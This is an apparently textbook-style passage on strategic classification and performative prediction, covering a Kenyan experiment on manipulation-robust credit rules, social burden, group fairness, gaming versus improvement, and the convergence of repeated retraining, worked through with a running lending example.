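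Where a good incentive-compatible rule exists, it is also easy to learn, because the number of examples needed depends at most on the size of the largest set of records in which nobody can change their record into another in the set, even through a series of moves. For bank balances that size is 1, whatever kinds of rule the institution considers. Such a rule also spares people from having to know how to manipulate their records. Zhang and Conitzer note that vulnerable communities often lack this kind of knowledge, and that wealthier parents often know better how to work a system that allocates places in public schools.

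### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports the only large test with real people. The test used the looser standard, which requires a rule to stay accurate while people respond to it. The researchers chose Kenya because phone apps there already made loans based on how applicants used their phones, and borrowers had begun to learn which habits raised their credit limits.

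Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for being classified in a certain way. With the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they built an app that recorded calls, texts, app use and other habits, but not the content of messages. They surveyed 1,557 people about their income and other characteristics, then gave them the app. Each week it offered a "challenge" with a cash reward.

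The experiment measured the cost of changing each habit by paying people to change it. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either no incentive or a price for one habit, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text sent. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the price took one of six levels, two of them negative, so some people lost money for each action. The researchers also ran focus groups to find the best ways of faking each habit and discussed such methods with every participant, to imitate what borrowers would work out over time.

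The model uses these responses to estimate what it costs people to change their habits. Suppose a rule pays β for each extra unit of a habit, and changing the habit by m units costs a person ½cm². The person's best choice is m = β/c, so c can be estimated from the β set in the experiment and the measured m. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per weekend call to someone outside their contacts led to about one more such call. The full estimates put c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.591 for making calls, which implies that 10 extra texts cost a typical person about 2 cents in effort and 10 extra calls about 30 cents.

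With several habits, β becomes a list of payment rates and the costs form a matrix Cᵢ for each person i. Someone whose natural habits are xᵢ will then present xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β. Ordinary regression chooses the payment rule α + β·x that comes closest to the right payment yᵢ on natural habits. The "strategy-robust" estimator instead solves

min over α and β of the average of [ yᵢ − α − β·(xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β) ]².

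The extra term Cᵢ⁻¹β is the change in habits that the rule itself will cause. If everyone changed their habits by the same amount, adjusting α would easily correct for it, much as the lender cancels its applicants' purchases by raising the cutoff. Errors come from differences in how much people change. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their habits than someone at the 10th.

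For the standard rule they used LASSO, a regression method that keeps only a few predictors. The rules for predicting income paid these amounts, in US cents per action:

| Weekly habit | Estimated cost c | Standard rule pays | Robust rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts between 6 and 10 pm | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

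The standard rule penalises texting heavily because high earners in the sample sent fewer texts. But texting is easy to change, so the robust rule cuts the penalty by almost three quarters and relies mostly on calls.

In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners, or intelligent, or active phone users. The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard or the robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or showed them the formula, with a calculator for trying out different habits. The table gives the typical error in a weekly payment (the root mean squared error), in dollars. The average payment was about $3.

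| Target | Rule shown to participants? | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Income | Yes | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| All three targets | No | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| All three targets | Yes | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% across the three targets. The robust rule's error after disclosure was only 8% higher than the secret standard rule's. The revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports increases of 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. By these estimates, the robust rule removed 59% of the increase in error caused by disclosure, but that share is very uncertain, with a standard error of 18.7 points.

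The evidence is weaker for income than for the three targets together. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so both rules made errors about as large as the payments themselves. The disclosed income rules were also in use for only 165 person-weeks. People who saw the income formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in control weeks, changes the standard rule rewarded, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out no change. The comparison of errors is probably sound because the rules were randomly assigned, but these data can't show precisely how people manipulated their habits.

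Few lenders could run a months-long experiment to measure what it costs people to change each habit. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 177 people, including researchers and American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. The costs implied by their guesses were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. The 2026 appendix describes a survey with hypothetical questions. For income, the model predicts an error of $3.64 for a disclosed rule built on the survey's answers, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for a rule built on the experiment. The survey-based rule would give most of the improvement for much less money, although nobody tested it on participants.

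### What qualified people pay

The estimator can include a further term for the effort that people spend on manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues remark that a profit-seeking firm might leave it out, and be satisfied with a rule that makes everyone spend effort on gaming. Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt (2019) gave part of this effort a name in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. The social burden of a classifier f is the average cost that qualified people must pay for it to accept them:

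E[ min over x' with f(x') = 1 of c(x, x') | y = 1 ].

The minimum is the price of the cheapest accepted features, and the condition y = 1 limits the average to qualified people.

In the lending example, qualified applicants start evenly spread between 6 and 10. With a cutoff of 6, they spend nothing. If the cutoff rises to 8, the half who start below 8 spend 1 on average and the rest still spend nothing, so the social burden is 0.5, a quarter of the loan's value.

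| Cutoff | Error after applicants respond | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.125 |

(At a cutoff of 9, applicants who start between 6 and 7 would face a cost of more than 2, so they don't try, but the definition still counts that cost.) Raising the cutoff from 6 to 7 removes half of the errors and adds a burden of 0.125, but removing the other half adds another 0.375. The burden grows with the square of the increase because a higher cutoff imposes a cost on more people and a larger cost on each of them.

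Applicants spend the same total amount at all four cutoffs, because a fifth of them are always close enough below the cutoff to reach it, and they pay 1 each on average. With a cutoff of 6, unqualified applicants pay the whole amount to get loans they will not repay. With a cutoff of 8, unqualified applicants spend nothing, and qualified applicants pay the whole amount to distinguish themselves from them. The lender benefits from fewer bad loans but bears none of this cost.

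Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for classifiers that accept people whose features make them likely enough to be qualified. Any gain to the institution from allowing for strategic behaviour comes with a higher social burden. The cutoff of 8 could still be right, since bad loans also hurt somebody. But the error rate alone is a poor basis for choosing between 7 and 8, and a lender that cared about its applicants' money might well choose 7.

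### Groups with unequal costs

The burden becomes a question of fairness when the same change is harder for some people than for others. A wealthy family can easily pay for test preparation, and in Kenya, people who described themselves as skilled with technology found it about 10% easier to change their phone habits. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) studied a learner facing two groups, one of which always finds the same change harder. They found that the learner's best rule tends to accept some unqualified people from the group that can change more easily and reject some qualified people from the other.

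Suppose the lender's applicants come from groups A and B, which have the same uniform distribution of scores. Raising a score by one point costs 1 in group A and 2 in group B, so applicants can raise their scores by up to 2 points in A and 1 point in B. A cutoff of 8 classifies everyone in A correctly but rejects B's qualified applicants who start between 6 and 7. A cutoff of 7 classifies everyone in B correctly but accepts A's unqualified applicants who start between 5 and 6. Any cutoff between 7 and 8 makes some of both mistakes. The social burden in group B is twice that in group A at every cutoff, so raising the cutoff widens the gap between them.

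Hu and colleagues found that a subsidy meant to help group B can make both groups worse off, as it does in the lending example. If B is slightly larger than A, the lender makes the fewest mistakes with a cutoff of 7. If the lender then pays half the price of every point that B's applicants buy, both groups have a reach of 2, so the lender raises the cutoff to 8 and makes no mistakes.

| | Without the subsidy (cutoff 7) | With the subsidy (cutoff 8) |
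|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10% of group A | none |
| Social burden in group A | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Social burden in group B | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the subsidy, group B's applicants pay half as much per point but need more points, because the lender raises the cutoff. Someone who starts at 7 used to get a loan without paying to raise their score and now pays 1. Nobody in group B gains, since the lender was already accepting all of the group's qualified applicants. The lender recovers the cost of the subsidy if its losses on bad loans to group A were large enough. The subsidy would have helped group B if the lender had kept the old cutoff, so the harm comes from the lender's freedom to adjust the cutoff afterwards.

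### Gaming and improvement

So far, raising a score has counted only as gaming, which leaves the true label unchanged. An action that also changes the label is an improvement. A borrower who pays off debts and can therefore afford the loan has improved, even if a higher score was the only motive.

Suppose that every point in the lending example is a real improvement, so that anyone who reaches 6 will repay, regardless of where they started. With a cutoff of 6, applicants who start between 4 and 6 add the missing points, get loans and repay them. The lender makes no errors, applicants who were already qualified bear no burden, and 60% of applicants get loans instead of 40%. Cutoffs of 7 and 8 also produce no errors, but they lead to fewer loans and a higher burden. If only half of each added point were real, the lowest cutoff without errors would be 7. The lender has less reason to guard against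 a change when more of it is real improvement.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, reach a similar ordering when repayment is a matter of probability. In their model, people who change their features get a new label, drawn with the probability that people with those features had before anyone moved. When there is one feature and the probability of repayment rises with it, the best cutoff is at least the one that ignores strategic behaviour and at most the one that treats all of it as gaming. The lower cutoff is usually too low because everyone who moves to reach it stops exactly there, where the probability of repayment is one half. A somewhat higher cutoff moves them to a point where they are more likely to repay.

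All of this assumes that the old probabilities still hold for people who changed their features. Shrivastava and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when features are skills or real credentials. It fails for the parents who buy an attic full of unread books, because the model would count the purchase as an improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) makes the general point that changing a feature improves the outcome only if the feature is one of its causes, and ordinary records show only that the two are correlated. The paper proves that any method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must also solve a nontrivial causal inference problem.

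The rule can influence which kind of change people choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model people who divide their effort between several activities, some of which the decision maker wants to encourage. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's exam mark and 2 to the homework mark, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 to the exam mark alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. If only the exam counts, an hour of preparing to cheat raises the grade more than an hour of study. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule can induce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too.

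Sometimes no classification rule can induce people to improve rather than game. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who can raise a score either by improving, which also raises the true attribute behind it, or by gaming, which raises only the score and takes less effort. In a single encounter the person always games, because both routes lead to the same decision. If encounters repeat, a skill acquired in one round saves effort in the next. Let γ be the fraction of a skill that survives to the next round and β the weight a person gives to the next round compared with this one. The long-run effort of improving is then 1 − βγ times the immediate effort, and nobody will ever improve if even this exceeds the effort of gaming. If β and γ are both 0.9, people may improve as long as doing so takes no more than about five times as much effort as gaming.

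The cutoffs still have to be right. Huang and colleagues study a series of levels in which a high score leads to promotion and a low one to demotion. They find that people may game their way past a cutoff that is too low and rely on the advantages of the next level, while a cutoff that is too high makes them game or give up. They prove that, under mild conditions, a well-chosen series can lead people to any level by honest effort alone, but the proof assumes that people plan perfectly, which real people do not.

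### When a change is an attack

Treating every successful change as an attack assumes that the change doesn't affect the true label. This is safe to assume for a few pixels in a photograph, but it has to be checked for a loan application, where the change may affect whether the applicant repays.

Suppose three applicants each present a score of 7 to a lender whose cutoff is 7. Anna, who was qualified all along, started at 6.5 and bought half a point. Ben, who is unqualified, started at 5.5 and bought a point and a half. Carla also started at 5.5, but she paid off her debts and can now afford the loan. All three changed their features because of the rule, and each change turned a rejection into an acceptance. That acceptance is a mistake only in Ben's case, while Anna paid to correct a mistake the rule would otherwise have made. A lender who treated any recent rise in score as an attack and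 rejected all three would make two mistakes, whereas accepting all three makes one.

To tell these cases apart, the lender needs evidence from outside the score about where the new points came from, such as an audit of some applicants. The size of the change and the motive don't separate them, because Ben's and Carla's changes are identical and all three people wanted a loan. Audits could also deter people like Ben from buying points.

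## Performative prediction: models that change their own data

A model can change its own data even when nobody is trying to game it. A navigation app that recommends the fastest route may send so many drivers that way that the route becomes slow. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative sentence because saying it makes the promise.

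Strategic classification derives changes in the data from each person's costs and gains. Performative prediction describes only the data that appear when a given model is in use, without modeling individual choices. It therefore covers drivers and borrowers as well as people who game a rule, but it explains less about why they act as they do.

### The distribution map

The central object is the distribution map D. For each model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of cases, both features and outcomes, that appears once θ is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it induces itself:

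PR(θ) = E over (x, y) from D(θ) of L(θ, x, y).

The model appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable point is a model θ_S with the lowest expected loss on D(θ_S), so retraining on data collected while θ_S is in use gives θ_S again.

Repeated retraining is the obvious way to look for a stable point. In each round, the modeller deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and sets θₜ₊₁ to the model that best fits those data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a stable point is easy to check, since it only has to be the best model for the data it induces. To check an optimum, the modeller has to know how well every other model would do on the data that model would induce.

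The map's output depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. This assumption fails if points that applicants bought last year still count this year. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the new data also depend on the old data, with similar convergence results under somewhat stronger conditions.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

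Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability

½ + μX + εθX.

The model predicts this probability as ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. For example, X could be a good or bad credit record, and Y = 1 could mean repayment. Then μ is the effect of the record itself, and ε is the effect of the prediction, since a lender that expects repayment charges less interest, which makes repayment more likely.

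Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Before any model is in use, borrowers with good records repay 70% of the time, so ordinary learning gives θ = 0.2. Once the lender uses this model, these borrowers repay 74% of the time. Retraining then gives θ = 0.24, and with further retraining θ rises to 0.248 and approaches 0.25. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable point, where retraining leaves θ unchanged, is μ/(1 − ε).

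The performative risk takes one line to work out. Squaring Y − ½ − θX and averaging gives ¼ − 2θ(μ + εθ) + θ², which is

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The minimum is at μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third here.

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, good record | Actual repayment, good record | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
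| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Only the stable model predicts the right repayment frequencies. The optimum overstates the chance that people with good records will repay and understates it for people with bad ones. Its loss is still lower, because its predictions push the two groups further apart and make their outcomes easier to predict. A model with low performative risk can therefore predict the wrong frequencies, and part of the improvement comes from worse outcomes for people with bad records.

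### When retraining settles down

Retraining can only settle down if small changes to the model cause small changes in the data. Perdomo and colleagues measure changes in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving a share s of the cases by a distance d takes s × d units of work. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

distance between D(θ) and D(θ') ≤ ε‖θ − θ'‖

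for any two models. (This ε has nothing to do with the limit on an attacker's changes.) In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 changes 2% of outcomes by 1, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

The theorem also needs two conditions on the loss. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, like a bowl with no flat parts. It must also be β-jointly smooth, meaning that its slope in θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in a data point. If these conditions hold and

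ε < γ/β,

then there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ'. Write G(θ) for the model that results from retraining on D(θ).

1. The data that the two models induce are at most ε‖θ − θ'‖ apart.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given model therefore differs between the two datasets by at most βε‖θ − θ'‖.
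3. At G(θ') the slope on the data from θ' is zero, because G(θ') is the best model for those data. On the data from θ, the slope at G(θ') is then at most βε‖θ − θ'‖.
4. By strong convexity, the slope on the data from θ grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its minimum, G(θ). So γ‖G(θ) − G(θ')‖ is at most βε‖θ − θ'‖.
5. Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by a factor of at most εβ/γ.

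If the factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same point from any starting model. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2. The distance to the stable point does shrink by that factor, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

When the conditions fail, retraining may never converge. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1 with squared loss, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. A traffic forecast would behave like this if every driver stayed away whenever it predicted a jam. Starting from 1, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No model is stable, and the performative optimum is ½, which is always off by ½.

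The data jump at ½ in that example, but retraining can also fail to converge when the data respond smoothly, if the response is too strong. If the outcome is 1 + εθ, retraining under squared loss replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 1, starting from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists. With ε = 2, a stable point exists at −1, but retraining from 0 moves away from it, to 1, 3 and 7.

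Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss has too little curvature, however weak the feedback is. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be ε times the last deployed θ. If that θ was even slightly positive, y is positive too, and retraining minimizes the loss by choosing −1. The next round chooses 1. The only stable point is 0, but retraining from any other point ends up alternating between −1 and 1, even if ε is a millionth.

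In practice the modeller sees only a sample of cases in each round. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining then gets close to the stable point if ε is below γ/(2β), but the number of cases their proof requires per round rises steeply with the number of features. With ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable point multiplies that number by about 2,000. They also show that repeated gradient descent, in which the modeller takes one small step before deploying the model again, converges under a stricter limit on ε.

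### The distance between stable and optimal models

Retraining looks for stability, but a modeller usually wants the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two kinds of model:

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where θ_O is a performative optimum, θ_S is a stable point, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. The argument is short. Call the distance d. On the stable model's data, the optimum does worse than the stable model by at least γd²/2, because of the curvature of the loss. The optimum can only make up for this by doing better on its own data, which are at most εd away, and so it can gain at most Lεd. Therefore γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and dividing by d gives the bound.

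In the coin example, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that stable points can be far from the optimum even for simple distribution maps, in which case retraining is provably the wrong method. Searching for the optimum directly is harder. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can curve downwards even when the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and retraining converges, so a step-by-step search may end at one edge of the permitted range and miss a better model at the other.

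### Strategic classification as a special case

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Its distribution map sends a classifier θ to the distribution obtained by drawing a person (x, y) from the original population, replacing x with the person's best response to θ, and keeping the label y. The performative risk is then the classifier's loss after everyone has responded. The leader's best commitment is by definition the classifier that minimises this loss, so a Stackelberg equilibrium is the same as a performative optimum. Stackelberg regret compares a learner's loss with that of the best fixed classifier, where the fixed classifier's loss is also measured after people respond to it.

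A stable classifier is the lender's best response to the current data, and those data are the applicants' best response to the classifier, so it resembles the Nash equilibrium of a game in which neither side commits first. When the convergence conditions hold, retraining reaches a stable classifier whose loss is close to that of the Stackelberg equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee that retraining can overcome strategic behaviour.

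They tested it in a simulation with real credit records from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. They took 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features each. Three of the features could move: how much of their available credit people used, and how many credit lines and property loans they had. The simulated lender used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. Each person wanted that weighted sum to be as low as possible and paid

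‖x' − x‖² / (2ε)

to change features from x to x'. A larger ε makes changes cheaper. The best response to a model with weights θ is to subtract εθ from the movable features, so ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a smaller version with two features, the stable point was close to the optimum for a small ε, and the model oscillated for a large one. The theorem's condition was much stricter than necessary. The penalty that made the loss strongly convex set γ at about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 was below that threshold. Repeated gradient descent also converged for small values of ε, although none of them met the condition that guarantees its convergence.

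Everyone in this simulation responds in the same way and by the same amount, whether or not the lender would have accepted them. In the Kenyan experiment of Björkegren and colleagues, much of the difficulty came from differences in how easily people could change their habits. The simulation therefore tests the convergence theorem on realistic features but provides little evidence about how a real lender's retraining would go.

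### Retraining the lender

The lending example shows how retraining can settle on a poor rule. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, applicants at 6 or above are qualified, and everyone will buy up to 2 points. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 6 and regularly refits it to the scores that applicants present. It changes the cutoff in steps of 0.01, and only if another cutoff would have made fewer mistakes on the latest data.

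With a cutoff of t, everyone who starts between t − 2 and t presents a score of exactly t. If t is between 6 and 8, the unqualified applicants in this group make up (8 − t)/10 of all applicants, and the qualified ones make up (t − 6)/10. The lender can keep accepting the group or reject it by moving the cutoff slightly above t.

| Current cutoff | Error if the lender keeps it | Apparent error if the lender moves just above it |
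|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 6.5 | 15% | 5% |
| 7 | 10% | 10% |
| 7.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% |

When the lender raises the cutoff from 6 to 6.01, the applicants follow, and the error falls only to 19.9%. Retraining keeps raising the cutoff t as long as t − 6 is less than 8 − t. The cutoff stops at 7 after 100 rounds, with an error of 10%.

A cutoff of 8 would have made no mistakes, but the lender has no reason to try it. On the data that a cutoff of 7 produces, a cutoff of 8 appears to wrongly reject the 20% of applicants who start between 6 and 8. Every cutoff from 7 to 8 is stable, because nobody presents a score in the two points below it and no higher cutoff does better on the resulting data. A lender that starts at 8 stays there, while one that starts at 6 stops at 7, the lowest stable cutoff.

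The convergence theorem doesn't apply here because the loss, a count of mistakes, is neither smooth nor strongly convex, so an arbitrarily small change in the data can alter which cutoff gives the fewest mistakes. The applicants' response isn't too abrupt. Raising the cutoff by 0.1 makes about a fifth of them buy another 0.1 points and 1% of them stop buying about 2 points, so the sensitivity is at most about 0.4.

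### Applicants who never move

The lowest stable cutoff disappears as soon as a few applicants fail to respond. Suppose a tenth of them never change their scores, and that their scores are spread evenly like everyone else's. The lender with a cutoff of t, between 6 and 8, now has a reason to lower it. The applicants who do move leave a gap below t, so lowering the cutoff to 6 changes no decision about them, and it corrects the lender's mistakes about the qualified people who stayed where they were. The apparent errors, in tenths of all applicants, are:

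- if the lender lowers the cutoff to 6: 0.9 × (8 − t)
- if the lender moves just above t: 0.9 × (t − 6) + 0.1 × (t − 6) = t − 6

Raising the cutoff looks better while t − 6 is less than 0.9 × (8 − t), or while t is below 13.2/1.9, about 6.95. At that point, lowering the cutoff to 6 looks slightly better, and the lender does so. The applicants respond, the cutoff starts climbing again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Over each cycle, the lender's actual error falls from 18% to about 10%, then returns to 18%. A constant cutoff of 8 would keep the error at 2%, all of it from qualified people who never move.

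Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that this happens for cutoffs on a single feature whenever the probability of being qualified rises steadily with that feature. If some people, but not all, never move, no cutoff is stable, even in the weaker sense that small changes to it would not help. Retraining then swings between the cutoff that ignores gaming and a higher one. As the share of people who never move goes to zero, the higher cutoff approaches the lowest cutoff that is stable when everyone best-responds. In the lending example, the higher cutoff is 6.67 when half never move and 6.995 when 1% never move. In a simulation with 100,000 people, retraining settled when everyone best-responded and oscillated substantially when a tiny share did not.

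The result is a reason to doubt predictions about retraining that assume perfect best responses, since some applicants will always be unaware of the rule. It is less of a problem for the performative optimum, which stays at 8 in the lending example as long as fewer than half of the applicants never move.

### Imperfect responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that the usual assumption in strategic classification, a rational agent who knows the rule exactly, is a poor microfoundation. The term comes from macroeconomics, where it means assumptions about individuals that support a theory of the whole economy. If people behaved like this agent, a classifier with a cutoff would leave a spike of people exactly at the cutoff and nobody just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best rates. The distribution of Yelp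 restaurant ratings also doesn't jump where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though restaurants can post fake reviews.

These data are weak evidence about how people game. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than one score, and the distribution would also be smooth if nobody gamed the score. Scores on New York school exams did spike just above the pass mark, but the spike came from teachers who adjusted the marks and could see exactly how many points a student needed. It disappeared after the state changed its grading procedures in 2012. The Kenyan experiment is better evidence of imperfect gaming, since participants who saw the formula tended to change their habits in the right direction but by widely varying amounts.

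Giving people different costs doesn't remove the spike, because costs affect who moves but not where they stop. If people best-respond only approximately, they can overshoot the cutoff but still never fall short of it. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore propose a "noisy response" model, in which each person responds perfectly to a cutoff of θ + η, where η is a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

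In the lending example with a cutoff of 7, suppose three applicants start at 5.5. One thinks the cutoff is 7.3, buys 1.8 points and gets a loan. Another thinks it is 6.8, buys 1.3 points and is rejected. The third thinks it is 7.6, decides that 2.1 points cost too much, and stays at 5.5. Nobody spends more than the loan is worth to them, which would not be true if the model instead added the random error to their final scores.

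The errors spread people out on both sides of the cutoff, so a small change in the cutoff causes a small change in the data and in the lender's best reply. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a locally stable cutoff then exists, meaning one where the error rate on the data it produces is at a local minimum or has zero slope. This holds whatever share of the population never moves. They don't prove that retraining will reach such a cutoff, though in their simulation the noise greatly reduced the oscillations.

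The choice of model also affects the burden on honest people. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider every one-feature model in which nobody puts more into gaming than they gain from it, and anyone accepted under one cutoff would also be accepted under a lower one. Under mild assumptions, the model in which everyone best-responds perfectly has the highest optimal cutoff of all these models, and so the highest social burden. For example, suppose 60% of the lender's applicants never move. A cutoff of 8, which is best if everyone moves, wrongly rejects 12% of all applicants and imposes a social burden of 0.5. A cutoff of 6, which the lender would choose if it ignored gaming, wrongly accepts 8% and imposes no burden.

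To use the noisy model, the lender has to know σ, which Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating from surveys about what people think the rule is. They bound the harm from a bad estimate, but the bound is too loose to reassure a lender much unless the estimate is almost exact. With one feature, it guarantees only that an estimate of σ² that is 10% too high raises the error rate by at most 32 percentage points.

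### Worst-case attackers in the same framework

Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that adversarial attacks are performative too, because the deployed model determines which altered inputs arrive. The recipe for strategic classification still applies if the most damaging allowed change replaces the best response. Each case (x, y) keeps its label, but x changes to whichever allowed input causes the classifier θ the largest loss. The performative risk is then exactly the quantity that Mądry and colleagues minimise in adversarial training, so adversarial training is a search for a performative optimum.

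Full retraining on past attacks is a different procedure, and it can do badly, as in the lending example. A worst-case attacker who can move any score by up to 2 points makes the lender wrong about 40% of applicants at every cutoff from 4 to 8. If the attacker always makes the smallest change that causes a mistake, then at a cutoff of 6, half of the misclassified applicants present exactly 6 and the other half present scores just below it. On these data, a slightly higher cutoff appears to halve the error by rejecting everyone near 6, and a slightly lower one appears to halve it by accepting them all. Whichever cutoff the lender chooses, the attacker adjusts and the error returns to 40%.

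No cutoff is stable against this attacker. For any cutoff between 4 and 8, the attack causes both wrongful acceptances, which a slightly higher cutoff would correct, and wrongful rejections, which a slightly lower one would correct. One of these groups always makes up at least a fifth of all applicants, so at least one of the two moves always looks better. A defender who judged each retrained model by its accuracy on the previous round's attacks would measure a large improvement every time, but would never get a large improvement once the attacker responded. Adversarial training avoids this by computing new attacks after each small adjustment to the model, just as repeated gradient descent redeploys the model after each step.

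### Faster convergence and stronger feedback

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that plain retraining can't be guaranteed to converge faster than the original theorem states under the same assumptions. On some problems that satisfy those assumptions, the distance to the stable point shrinks no faster than by the factor εβ/γ per round. A faster guarantee needs stronger assumptions or a different procedure.

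Their procedure trains each new model on a mixture of data from several earlier rounds. Suppose the outcome is 1 − 1.1θ, so it falls as the prediction θ rises. Starting from 0, plain retraining under squared loss gives predictions of 0, 1, −0.1 and 1.11, with widening swings. If the modeller averages the last two datasets, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.45, 0.20, 0.64 and 0.54, and they converge to the stable point at 0.476. Averaging partly cancels the swings but doesn't change which models are stable.

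Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging two rounds raises the limit on the strength of feedback from 1 to about 1.155. Their proof uses a different measure of sensitivity, which compares models by their predictions and data by their probabilities, so the new limit doesn't carry over to the condition of Perdomo and colleagues. For example, if the outcome is 1 + 1.1θ, where θ is the prediction, θ grows without bound with or without averaging.

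*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) allows feedback of any strength but assumes a simple form for it, in which the average outcome for a case is αf* + βf. Here f is the deployed prediction and f* is a "stable signal" that the model doesn't affect. In Hardt's example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video. The signal is the video's quality, and the feedback arises because the site displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them longer.

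Suppose α is 1 and β is 3. Each round of plain retraining triples any difference between two starting models, so the predictions explode. Hardt adds a penalty δf² for large predictions, and retraining then turns f into

(αf* + βf) / (1 + δ).

With δ = 6, each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 3/7, and the predictions settle at a quarter of f*. The site ranks its videos correctly by quality, but people watch each one for seven times as long as it predicts. The penalty would suit a site that only needs a ranking, but not a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities.

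A modeller can use the same formula to measure the feedback. In the coin example, which fits it, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2 and then 0.24. The second change is a fifth of the first, so ε is 0.2, and the modeller can calculate the stable point of 0.25 without further rounds. Because the coin's formula is known, they can also calculate the optimum of one third. The shortcut to the stable point fails if the strength of the feedback changes between rounds.

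Gaming by loan applicants doesn't have this form. With a cutoff of 6, everyone who presents a score of 7 will repay, but with a cutoff of 7 only half of the people presenting that score will, because unqualified applicants now game their scores up to 7. The drop depends on which applicants moved to 7, not on the model's prediction for that score, so a penalty on large predictions wouldn't solve the lender's problem.

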